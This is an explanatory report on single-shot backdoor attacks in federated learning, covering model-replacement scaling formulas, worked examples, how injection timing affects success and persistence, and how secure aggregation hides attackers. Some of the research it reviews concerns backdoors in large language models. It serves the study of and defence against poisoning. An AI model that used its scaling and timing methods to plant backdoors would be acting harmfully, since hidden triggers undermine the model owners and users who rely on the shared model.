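# Poisoning a single training round: how the timing of a backdoor attack affects model accuracy, detection and persistence

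## What does it mean to poison a single training round, and why would an attacker do it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or company, trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server averages the results into one shared model. Participants never send their data to the server, so there is little way to check what they trained on. A malicious participant can use this to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. The attacker can send poisoned updates in many rounds of training (a multi-shot attack) or in only one (a single-shot attack). This choice affects the model's accuracy, the chance of detection and how long the backdoor lasts.

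### One round of federated learning

In each round, the server picks some of the registered participants at random and sends them the current model. Each participant briefly trains the model on its own data, which changes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. It then subtracts the weights it received from its new weights and returns the difference as its update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old model, and the next round starts from the result. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) builds on essentially this cycle, as does *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the single-shot attack.

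Averaging dilutes each participant's update. If ten participants count equally, an update that would change a model weight by 0.5 on its own changes it by 0.05 in the shared model. The dilution is much greater in large systems. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) says a realistic mobile system has ten million users or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Some versions of the procedure give more influence to participants with more data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for attacks and defences, counts all participants equally because a malicious participant could otherwise gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

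Even honest updates differ widely. One phone may hold messages in Spanish about football and another a nurse's messages in English, and each pulls the shared model towards its owner's habits. Local data sets are also small, so a local model tends to overfit, picking up the quirks of a few hundred examples and doing worse on everyone else's. In the handwriting data that Sun and colleagues used, each of 3,383 writers contributed roughly 100 images in a personal style. Averaging cancels much of this variation, and cancels more of it as the model nears convergence, when further honest training changes the model very little. The variation that remains makes attackers harder to spot. The server can't simply reject every unusual update, because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out, federated learning is meant to learn from unusual data.

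How much the server can check depends on whether it sees individual updates. In the basic procedure it does, so it can measure each update's size or compare it with the others. But the server can sometimes also recover parts of a participant's data from its update. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding the individual updates. In the original protocol, each pair of participants agrees on a string of random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the updates are added together, so the server can see only their total. Mehmood and colleagues achieve the same result by having participants split their updates into encrypted shares, which a small committee adds up.

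The privacy of secure aggregation also protects attackers, because the server cannot tell that a round contained a malicious update or who sent it. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, an overview of backdoor attacks by several participants at once, confirm that the protocol removes the signal on which most server-side filters rely. The server can still examine the combined update or the behaviour of the resulting model, but those methods reduce accuracy somewhat or need extra resources, such as a trusted set of clean data. Dao and colleagues' defence tests assume a server that can read every update, so their results for filters do not apply to a system with secure aggregation.

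Some shared training splits up the model as well as the data. In pipeline training, which suits models too large for one participant's machine, each participant holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this with arrangements in which every participant needs room for the whole model. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a malicious participant can alter its own layers directly. The unit of time in pipeline training is a training step instead of a round.

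### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) gives the example of a backdoored detector that reads road signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign. A backdoor is harder to catch than an attack meant only to ruin the model, because it leaves overall accuracy intact and the defender does not know in advance which inputs to test.

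The attacker has to balance three quantities. The attack success rate is the share of trigger inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Lian and colleagues count only inputs whose correct answer differs from the attacker's target, because a model without a backdoor could also give the target answer on the others. Main-task accuracy, or utility, is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The chance of detection has no agreed measure. For servers that filter updates, Dao and colleagues report the share of malicious updates that the filter catches, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and the rate of false alarms in rounds without an attacker.

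An attacker can rarely strengthen a backdoor without making it easier to detect or making the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Training harder on trigger inputs, or enlarging the update, raises the attack success rate but moves the model further from where honest training would have put it. The update then stands out more and may reduce main-task accuracy, which can also alert the server to the attack. An update small enough to avoid detection may leave no backdoor after averaging.

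Researchers also track the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the last poisoned update for which the attack success rate stays above a stated threshold. Dao and colleagues set the threshold at 50%. Lian and colleagues classify success recorded while poisoned updates are still arriving as evidence of exposure, not persistence. Twelve of the nineteen studies they reviewed reported no period of purely honest training.

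### Attack schedules

In the single-shot experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server selected one malicious participant in one round, and 95 rounds with only honest participants followed. A single poisoned round can also include several attackers, and Dao and colleagues have every malicious participant join the same round.

In other experiments, the attacker poisons rounds at fixed intervals. Sun and colleagues set the interval by the share of participants the attacker controlled. With 30 participants per round, controlling 3.3% meant one malicious participant in every round, and controlling 0.33% meant one in every tenth round. They compared this with random selection, in which the server draws participants by chance, so a round may contain no malicious participants or several. The two schedules gave similar results, though fixed intervals were slightly more effective.

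In a continuous window, the attacker takes part in every round for a stretch of training. This schedule gives the attacker the most opportunity, but it is hard to arrange. According to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), servers in real systems rarely select the same participant for many rounds in a row. That paper instead scattered 50 or 100 poisoned rounds at random over the first 500. Dao and colleagues combine the two approaches in their main tests, where malicious participants attack whenever the server selects them within a window of 300 rounds.

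Researchers sometimes use "single-shot" more loosely than these definitions suggest. In a well-known attack that Xie and colleagues published in 2020, four participants each submit one poisoned update, in four different rounds. Researchers call this single-shot because each attacker acts only once, even though four poisoned updates go into the shared model.

### Other meanings of "one-shot"

The related term "one-shot" has several meanings. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) uses "one-shot poisoning" to mean that the attacker corrupts one batch of training data in the life of a model that its owner keeps updating. The attacker can poison a lot of data, by default 10% of the data for one training run, but has no control over the training itself and cannot enlarge an update. A participant in federated learning is in nearly the opposite position,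 because it fully controls its own training but its update has little weight in the average.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example can be enough, with high probability, to backdoor simple linear models and a common type of neural network, even if the attacker knows only coarse facts about the rest of the data and the training procedure. They left open whether a filter would catch the example. Cryptographers also use the term "one-shot" for aggregation protocols in which each participant sends a single message per round, but this use is unrelated to poisoning.

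This report focuses on a single poisoned round and uses evidence on a single poisoned batch for comparison, because both show what happens to a backdoor when the attacker stops and clean training continues.

### Why an attacker would settle for one round

An attacker often has no alternative to poisoning a single round. A system with ten million users that selects 1,000 of them per round reaches any given phone once in 10,000 rounds on average, and common image and text tasks converge in fewer rounds than that, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Someone who has compromised one phone may therefore get one chance or none. The backdoor may not need to last long, either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even a single round, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even if a later update closes it.

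A single poisoned update also gives the server less to inspect. Suppose a filter has a 5% chance of catching each poisoned update. An attacker who sends one update then has a 95% chance of escaping detection, compared with about 36% for an attacker who sends twenty. This calculation overstates the advantage, though, because it assumes the single update is no more conspicuous than each of the twenty. Some defences also depend on repetition. FoolsGold compares participants' contributions over many rounds to find those that resemble one another, so it has little history to use against a participant who misbehaves only once.

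An attacker who can plant a backdoor in one step doesn't risk having honest training erase a partly built one. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) models shared training as a chain of steps, each performed by a malicious trainer with probability p, and assumes that the backdoor needs τ malicious steps. In the attacker's best case, honest steps leave partial progress intact, and the expected wait is τ/p steps. In the worst case, one honest step erases all progress, so the attacker needs τ malicious steps in a row, and the expected wait is (1 − p^τ)/((1 − p)p^τ) steps. With p at 0.1 and τ at 3, the expected wait is 30 steps in the best case and 1,110 in the worst. With τ at 1, it is 10 steps in both cases, because there is no partial progress to erase.

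A forceful poisoned update may reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but honest training in later rounds uses many such inputs and pushes the weights back towards good answers. Few honest participants hold data that resembles the trigger, so their training does less to remove the backdoor, and does so only incidentally. The attacker is relying on main-task accuracy to recover faster than the backdoor fades.

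*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats repeated poisoning as more realistic in practice than a single strategic strike near convergence, because repeated poisoning requires no special access. This objection is mainly to the timing, since an attacker who cannot choose when to strike may still have only one round in which to do it.

### What it costs

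The clean training that repairs side effects also gradually removes the backdoor. Li and colleagues proved, for models with a simple enough error function, that sufficient clean training returns a poisoned model to the state that clean training alone would have produced. Their bound on the time this takes grows with the poisoned share of the data. Neural networks do not meet the proof's assumptions, but in experiments, image classifiers behaved much like the models in the proof. Over repeated clean updates, the attack success rate declined gradually while ordinary accuracy held steady. In the 2018 federated experiments, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% immediately after the poisoned round and then fell, although even a rather weak text backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

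Newer experiments indicate how much durability an attacker gives up by injecting only once. Lian and colleagues reproduced the attack of Xie and colleagues on an image classifier, using enlarged updates, and every variant reached an attack success rate of 90 to 98% immediately after the last injection. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher for four attackers who had each injected the complete trigger once than for one attacker who had injected it once. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four. Repeated injection therefore made little difference at first but a considerable difference after 100 rounds, and the number of attackers hardly mattered.

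Concentrating the attack seems to have a similar drawback even when the number of poisoned updates stays the same. In another of their comparisons, four attackers either took part when randomly selected over 200 rounds or joined every one of 20 rounds. They sent roughly the same expected number of updates under both schedules and did not enlarge them. The short burst had a higher success rate at the end of the attack (92% against 87%) but a lower one after 100 honest rounds (32% against 53%). Neither schedule is a single-shot attack, and the results cover one image task and one type of network.

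The other drawback is that the one update must be strong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who trained on poisoned data and sent in the result without scaling it up failed to plant a backdoor in a single round, because averaging diluted the update too much. Single-shot attackers therefore usually scale up their update, a technique known as model replacement. The enlarged update stands out more from honest ones. Dao and colleagues found that some robust aggregation rules, which replace plain averaging to limit the influence of unusual updates, defend better against it than against the subtler updates of a multi-shot attack.

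## How can one update in one round change the whole model?

The server combines updates with a fixed formula, so a participant who knows the formula can work out what to send to get a particular result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this technique, called model replacement, in 2018, and researchers still design defences against it. For example, *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat to its training method.

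### The averaging rule

In the 2018 paper, the server computes the new shared model as

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ(Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the shared model at the start of the round and G′ is the shared model at the end. Lᵢ is participant i's local model after training on its own data, so Lᵢ − G is that participant's update. The sum runs over the m participants in the round, and n is the total number registered in the system. The server's learning rate, η, controls how far the shared model moves in response to the updates. The rule applies to each weight separately.

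If η equals n/m, the new model is the average of the local models. With a smaller η, the shared model moves only part of the way towards that average. The image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 100 participants, ten per round and an η of 1, so the model moved a tenth of the way each round. Their text experiments had 83,293 participants, 100 per round and an η of 800, so the model moved about 96% of the way.

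An ordinary poisoned update shrinks by a factor of n/η before it reaches the shared model. This factor was about 100 in both sets of experiments. The text system averaged updates from 100 participants. The image system averaged updates from only ten, but its low learning rate shrank the poisoned update by another factor of ten.

Many later papers instead use n for the number of participants in the round. The factor is often the same, because these papers also choose a different η. With ten participants per round and an η of 0.1, for instance, it is again 100.

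Averaging dilutes each participant's update, but not all shared training uses averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that some older forms of distributed training apply each participant's update directly to the shared model. In those systems, an attacker can plant a backdoor just by training on poisoned data.

### Cancelling the dilution

Suppose the attacker has trained a model X that performs the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. The attacker wants the server to end the round with X as the shared model. Putting X in place of G′ and solving for the attacker's own update gives

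attacker's update = (n/η)(X − G) − (sum of the honest updates)

The attacker can't see the honest updates, so it leaves out the second term and sends (n/η)(X − G). The server multiplies this by η/n, which cancels the scaling. The new shared model is then X plus η/n times the sum of the honest updates. The smaller this remainder is, the closer the shared model is to X.

Suppose n is 100, η is 1, and one weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.56 in the attacker's model. The attacker wants to move the shared weight by 0.06, but an unscaled update moves it by only 0.0006. If the attacker multiplies the update by 100 and sends 6.0, the weight moves by the full 0.06.

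The round also includes nine honest participants. Early in training, most of their updates may change the weight in the same direction. If the nine updates add up to 1.8, they shift the weight by 0.018. Near convergence, they may add up to only 0.02, which shifts it by 0.0002.

| Stage of training | Shift from honest updates | Final weight, unscaled attack | Final weight, scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
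| Early | 0.018 | 0.5186 | 0.5780 |
| Near convergence | 0.0002 | 0.5008 | 0.5602 |

In the early round, the scaled attack overshoots its target of 0.56 by almost a third of the intended move, but near convergence it reaches the target almost exactly. A real model has millions of weights, each with its own remainder, and large remainders can destroy the combination of weights that produces the backdoor. Model replacement can work in any round, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found it more effective near convergence.

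The remainder can be small even if the individual honest updates are not, because they can cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rely on this cancellation, while Sun and colleagues assume that the honest updates have become small. In either case, the attacker's update stands out. In the early round of the example, the honest updates average 0.2 for this weight, and the attacker sends 6.0.

The scaling factor changes if the server gives more influence to participants with more data. Sun and colleagues calculate it by dividing the total number of examples in the round by the attacker's number, and then by the server's learning rate. In a round of 30 participants with equal amounts of data and a learning rate of 1, the factor is 30. An attacker with less data than the others needs a larger factor.

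When several attackers act in the same round, *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) divides the scaling factor by the number of attackers. Without this division, four attackers who each scaled by 100 in the example above would move the weight by 0.24 instead of 0.06. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, saw this kind of overshoot when the four participants in their attack all sent fully scaled updates in one round. The combined change was so large that the model stopped working properly on ordinary inputs, and the attack also performed poorly.

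### The single-shot experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on images and text. For the image task, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 simulated participants and trained a network with 2.7 million weights. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds.

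The text task was to predict the next word in a Reddit post, using a network with 10 million weights. Each of the 83,293 participants was a real Reddit user with 150 to 500 posts from one month. The backdoor made the model complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose.

Each run had five honest rounds before the poisoned one and 95 after it. On both tasks, the attack success rate jumped to almost 100% and then declined. Main-task accuracy was unaffected because the attacker had trained the replacement model on ordinary examples as well as backdoor ones, but some later experiments did find a temporary drop. A variant of the attack planted ten text backdoors at once.

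Model replacement also planted a backdoor triggered by altered pixels. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant it in one round, as it had with the earlier backdoors. The success rate stayed at 10%, which is no better than chance because a tenth of the images really do show birds.

Two features of the image experiment make its results look stronger than they are. The researchers gave only the attacker pictures with the backdoor feature, so no honest participant trained the model to label such pictures correctly. They acknowledge that the model forgets a backdoor faster if honest participants hold similar pictures. They also measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so a score near 100% does not show that the backdoor would work on a wide range of new pictures.

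Some backdoors lasted longer than others. One triggered by a striped wall behind the car worked better than one triggered by green paint, and text backdoors faded faster when the trigger sentence was common. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training overwrites the green-paint and common-sentence backdoors sooner because honest participants' data overlaps more with their triggers, but they did not test this directly.

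Other groups have since confirmed that scaling matters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested one attacker on four image collections, again with 100 participants and ten per round. After one unscaled update, the attack's average success rate was 1.68% on CIFAR-10 and below 3% on every collection. After one update scaled by 100, it was about 99% or higher on all four. The exact figure for CIFAR-10, 99.82%, is less certain because the paper prints an identical row of results for another collection, which may be a copying error.

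Dao and colleagues measured success rates of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwriting for a scaled single-shot attack against plain averaging. Their attacker was stronger than the one in 2018 because it controlled a tenth of all participants, who all acted in the same round.

The 2018 models were small even for their time, and the server used plain averaging with no defence against large updates. Newer evidence from much larger models supports only part of the argument. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) trained language models with 7 billion weights among ten participants for 100 rounds. The attack success rate stayed below 1% when one participant unknowingly held poisoned data, but exceeded 60% when four did. This suggests that averaging can dilute a lone source of poison in models of this size,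 even over many rounds. No participant scaled an update, so the experiment did not test whether one scaled update would overcome the dilution.

### Why the image backdoor faded and came back

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate dropped after the poisoned round and then rose again without further poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's low learning rate, which changes the weights in small steps. The attacker finds a backdoored model close to the current shared model, but most models immediately around the backdoored one do not contain the backdoor. Honest participants take larger steps, so their next few updates move the shared model out of this small region and the success rate falls.

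The poisoned round has still moved the shared model towards the backdoor. Many combinations of weights can give a neural network good accuracy, and some of those in that direction also contain the backdoor. As honest training continues, the model is likely to converge to one of them. The attacker could avoid the initial drop by training with a higher learning rate, but the resulting model might differ enough from the shared one to look suspicious.

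This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In another experiment in the same paper, the attacker used a much lower learning rate and kept its update within a size limit. The drop and recovery also disappeared there, although under this explanation smaller steps should make the drop more likely. Because the researchers changed more than one thing at once, the result neither confirms the explanation nor rules it out.

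The text model showed no such drop. About 94% of its weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A participant changes a word's embedding only if the word occurs in their own data. If the trigger sentence is rare, honest training seldom changes the weights the backdoor depends on.

The pattern on CIFAR-10 has recurred in later work. Xie and colleagues saw the success rate drop and then slowly rise when one attacker inserted the complete trigger. Nguyen and colleagues found that the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell at first, began to rise after about 20 rounds and reached nearly 70% by round 100. On their other three image collections, it fell towards zero and stayed there. They used the same type of network for one of these, Tiny-ImageNet, as for CIFAR-10, so the network type alone cannot explain the recovery.

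The recovery also makes a backdoor's lifespan harder to measure. A researcher who stops counting when the success rate first falls below 50% would record a short lifespan for a backdoor that later returns. A server operator who tests the model during the dip could conclude too early that honest training has removed the backdoor.

### Weaker scaling

An attacker does not need to replace the model completely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the scaling factor on the text task, where full replacement required a factor of 100. That factor gave a 100% attack success rate in the next shared model. Smaller factors still gave high rates, presumably because a backdoor works as soon as the attacker's answer scores higher than the correct one, which can happen before every weight reaches its target. In the one-weight example, a factor of 40 would move the weight from 0.50 to 0.524, or 40% of the way.

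Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with their four-participant attack. The success rate passed 90% at a scaling factor of about 40 and barely changed at larger factors. Those larger factors still helped the attacker, because more of the backdoor survived the honest rounds that followed.

Stronger scaling also makes the update easier to notice. A backdoored model's update grows in proportion to the scaling factor, so even a factor of 40 makes it 40 times as large as it would be without scaling. Researchers usually measure this size by the update's norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights). A server that can see individual updates may reject or shrink one that large.

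The size of the update also depends on what the backdoor has to change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared five versions of one text backdoor, all with a scaling factor of 80. The norm of the update ranged from 26.7 to 89.5, depending on how common the words were, so the scaling factor alone does not determine how visible an attack will be.

### Poisoning repeatedly instead

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled a fixed share of the participants and attacked whenever the server selected one of them. If the server selected several at once, they split a single replacement update between them. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds and compared it with that of unscaled data poisoning.

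On the image task, an attacker who scaled its updates and controlled 1% of participants did as well as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20%. In a system of 100 participants, the first attacker would control one participant, which random selection would pick about ten times in 100 rounds. The second attacker's 20 participants would be picked about 200 times in total, so roughly ten scaled updates achieved as much as 200 unscaled ones.

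On the text task, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of participants, or about eight people, achieved an average success rate of 50%. The server selected 100 of the 83,293 participants per round, so it would pick one of those eight about once in 100 rounds on average. At this level, the "repeated" attack often amounts to a single poisoned round or none. The 50% figure is an average over the whole period, including any rounds before the attacker's first chance to act, so it does not show how strong the backdoor was at any one moment.

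The paper is inconsistent about how many participants an attacker would need to get the same result through data poisoning. The number is 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,080, in the results section. Either way, the attacker would need at least 50 times as many participants without scaling.

An attacker who can take part in many rounds can plant a backdoor without sending a conspicuously large update. In the one-weight example, an unscaled update that moves the weight by 0.0006 would have to be repeated for 100 rounds to move it the full 0.06, even if honest training reversed none of that change. When Nguyen and colleagues had one attacker send an unscaled update in each of 200 rounds, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 reached 85.86%, compared with 1.68% after a single unscaled update.

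## Does it matter which round is poisoned?

The choice of round usually matters when an attacker sends a single scaled-up update. A backdoor planted near convergence tends to start out stronger and last longer than one planted early in training. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models, though. Several other experiments on timing studied repeated poisoning or attacks without a trigger, and some of their results seem to contradict this pattern for reasons that don't apply to a single round.

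### Dilution and overwriting

Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, gave two reasons why backdoors planted early in training are weak. First, large honest updates in the poisoned round dilute the backdoor by pulling the shared model away from the one the attacker wanted. Second, honest updates stay large for many more rounds, and each round changes the weights that hold what is left of the backdoor, gradually overwriting it.

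The one-weight example from the discussion of model replacement shows how much overwriting can matter. The attacker wanted to move a weight by 0.06, and honest updates shifted it by 0.018 in an early round or 0.0002 near convergence. If honest training after the attack pushed the weight back by the same amount every round, it would undo the attacker's change in less than four rounds at the early rate, but would need 300 rounds at the rate near convergence.

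Dilution lowers the attack success rate immediately after the poisoned round, while overwriting makes it fall faster afterwards. Both reduce the average success rate over the following rounds, so that average alone does not show which one is responsible.

Honest updates have less effect later in training, partly because they have less in common. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that early in training the model learns patterns common to all participants, such as frequent words or basic shapes in images. The honest updates are therefore similar and add up to a large change. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and largely cancel out.

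Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, measured the size of honest and poisoned updates on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The honest updates shrank as training progressed because honest participants had less to correct. The poisoned updates were consistently larger and stayed about the same size, since the poisoned data continued to contradict what the model had learned. The attackers only altered their data, so even an attacker who does not scale up an update gains influence relative to honest participants as training goes on.

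### Single injections at different rounds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested timing on their next-word task by using single-shot attacks to plant the same text backdoor at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted later tended to last a long time.

The paper is ambiguous about when the durable period begins. It refers to backdoors injected after 1,000 rounds and adds "90% of training time" in parentheses. The run lasted 10,000 rounds, so this probably means that the 9,000 rounds after that point make up 90% of training. If so, a randomly chosen round would have a nine-in-ten chance of falling in the durable period, and poor timing would rarely protect the model. If it instead means that the model had completed 90% of its training by round 1,000, the durable period would be much shorter. The experiment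 also used only one backdoor.

In *BaFFLe*, a paper on a defence in which participants help check the shared model, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) found that early image backdoors disappeared even faster. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 participants, ten per round, and had one participant carry out model replacement in rounds 100 and 300. The backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. After each injection, the attack success rate dropped sharply within one round. Both injections came before the model began to stabilise, at around round 530.

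A backdoor can return after such a drop, as the 2018 image backdoor did. Here, however, 200 rounds passed between the two early injections, and more than 200 passed between the second injection and the next attack. Andreina and colleagues concluded that neither early injection affected the model in the long run.

They saw a similar but weaker pattern on a handwriting task with 3,550 participants, and attributed the difference to slower convergence. That comparison is less informative because the handwriting attack was different, relabelling a whole class of characters and using no special feature as a trigger.

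The experiment is better evidence that early backdoors fade than that late ones last, because no late backdoor had to survive a long period of honest training. Its purpose was to test a detector, so the attacker struck every 15 rounds once the model had stabilised. In a separate test on a model that had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds, the attacker struck three times within 11 rounds, and the experiment ended ten rounds later.

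Liu and colleagues compared timing more systematically, on a much easier task. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The model began to converge at about round 20. One participant sent a scaled poisoned update in round 11, 16 or 21, and they averaged the attack success rate over the next ten rounds. They repeated this for four ways of dividing the data, varying whether all ten digits were about equally common overall and whether participants' collections differed from one another moderately or greatly.

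| Digits overall | Differences between participants | Poisoned in round 11 | Round 16 | Round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | Moderate | 95.8% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Equally common | Large | 52.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Some rarer | Moderate | 15.5% | 57.7% | 64.4% |
| Some rarer | Large | 48.7% | 69.0% | 70.3% |

Timing made no difference when the digits were equally common and participants differed only moderately. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in every case, which left little room for improvement. Timing had the clearest effect in the third row, where attacking in round 16 instead of round 11 raised the average success rate from about 15% to 58%. The success rate also rose in the other two rows, but the results varied widely depending on which participant was the attacker. In the last row, the success rate for round 11 has a spread of 41 percentage points in either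 direction.

The same paper offers a more direct test of the explanation. In some runs, the attacker's participants spent the preliminary rounds helping the model learn its ordinary task faster, and then one of them planted the backdoor. If large honest updates weaken an early backdoor, faster convergence should strengthen it. In the third row of the table, the average success rate after an injection in round 11 rose from 15% to 45% when 5% of participants helped, and to about 65% when 10% or 20% did. In the first row, where the attack already worked almost perfectly, the help made no consistent difference. The spread was again large, at 25 to 28 points in the third row, but the direction of the change fits the explanation.

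Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that does not fit this pattern. In this attack, designed by Xie and colleagues, four participants each contribute part of a backdoor in a different round. Liu and colleagues timed it to finish in round 11, 16 or 21, and in all four data arrangements it did worse the later it finished. When digits were equally common and participants' data differed greatly, its average success rate fell from 78% when it finished in round 11 to 12% when it finished in round 21. The researchers suggest that honest updates disrupt the partial backdoor between injections, which could explain why the attack was often weaker than a single injection. This does not explain why finishing later made it weaker still, because honest updates shrink as training proceeds and should therefore disrupt a later attack less.

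### Poisoning before or after the midpoint of training

A frequently cited comparison of early and late poisoning, in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), tested label flipping rather than backdoors. In label flipping, malicious participants relabel all their examples of one class as another. They might label every dog as a cat, for example, so that the model misclassifies ordinary pictures of dogs. The attack uses no trigger, and anyone who tests the model on that class can see the damage.

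This difference affects how long the attack lasts. Honest participants hold many correctly labelled pictures of dogs, so their training directly counteracts label flipping in every round, but it counteracts a backdoor only incidentally. Label flipping should therefore fade faster than a backdoor, so measuring how long it lasts doesn't establish how long a backdoor would last.

Tolpegin and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for 200 rounds, with five of the 50 participants taking part in each round. A tenth of the participants were malicious and took part only before round 75 or from round 75 onwards. By round 75, the models were improving more slowly. The researchers measured the share of pictures from the attacked class that the model still recognised.

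Models poisoned early recovered quickly once the malicious participants left, and usually finished at about the same level as unpoisoned models. A few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer to converge, but they still caught up.

The effects of late poisoning were also short-lived. Recognition of the attacked class dropped sharply in rounds with many malicious participants and returned to normal soon after their number fell. The participants in the last round mattered most. If at least one of them was malicious, the final model's recognition rate for the attacked class was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if all were honest. In the worst case, where the attackers relabelled coats as shirts, the model recognised 51.5% of coats instead of 89.6%.

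Late poisoning can therefore do more damage without being more durable, because the model's owner may release the model before honest training has repaired it. If five of 50 participants are malicious and five are selected at random for each round, the last round includes at least one malicious participant about 42% of the time. The owner could reduce this risk by running some extra rounds with trusted participants, or by comparing the last few versions of the model before choosing one to release. Neither precaution would help much against a backdoor that survives for hundreds of rounds.

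Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on CIFAR-10, where malicious participants poisoned one class in either the first 120 or the last 60 of 200 rounds. Later honest training corrected the early poisoning, while the late poisoning did more damage to the model at round 200. The two studies are not fully independent, since Ling Liu is an author of both papers. The attackers were also unusually active, since they made up a tenth of participants but each update had a 60 to 90% chance of coming from one of them.

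### Starting too late

Wei and colleagues also found that altered data usually needed several rounds to have a noticeable effect on the shared model, so attacks that began just before the end of training or stopped too soon failed. Once established, the effect could last for another 30 to 50 rounds of honest training. This is longer than Tolpegin and colleagues' results suggest, perhaps because malicious participants had supplied most of the updates.

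Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, found a similar limit for backdoors. They trained a CIFAR-10 model for 500 rounds with 100 participants, 30 of them malicious. The malicious participants behaved honestly until a chosen round, which ranged from 1 to 450, and from then on poisoned their data whenever the server selected them. Starting at round 100 worked notably well, although the researchers had expected the best start to be at about round 200, when the model converged. The latest starts did worse, and the researchers suggest that they left the model too little time to learn the backdoor.

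These results concern sustained poisoning, where an attacker who starts earlier also poisons more rounds. An attacker who started at round 100 had 400 rounds to poison, while one who started at round 450 had only 50. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of sending more poisoned updates. With model replacement, one scaled update can plant a working backdoor immediately, so an attacker loses nothing by waiting until a late round, except perhaps the chance to attack again.

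Another reason to read Hao and colleagues' result cautiously is that their malicious participants fitted the triggers to the shared model as it stood when the poisoning began. Changing the starting round therefore also changed the triggers. The triggers were effective even without poisoning, because they exploited weaknesses that an ordinary model already has. On a model trained without poisoned data, they produced the attacker's chosen answer 77.4% of the time on average, compared with 88.8% on the poisoned model. Poisoning added only about 11 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about when poisoning is most effective at implanting a backdoor.

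Hao and colleagues chose round 200 over round 100 for their main experiments because the model was more accurate on ordinary images when poisoning began later. The round that worked best for the backdoor was therefore not the best one for the attack as a whole.

### Measuring how long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor's lifespan depends on how strong it is just after the attack, how fast it fades and where researchers set the threshold. The table shows a simplified calculation in which the attack success rate starts at either 100% or 60% and loses a fixed share of its current value in every honest round. It gives the number of rounds for which the rate stays at or above each threshold.

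| Success rate after the attack | Share lost per round | Lifespan at a 50% threshold | Lifespan at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 68 rounds | 160 rounds |
| 60% | 1% | 18 rounds | 109 rounds |
| 100% | 5% | 13 rounds | 31 rounds |
| 60% | 5% | 3 rounds | 21 rounds |

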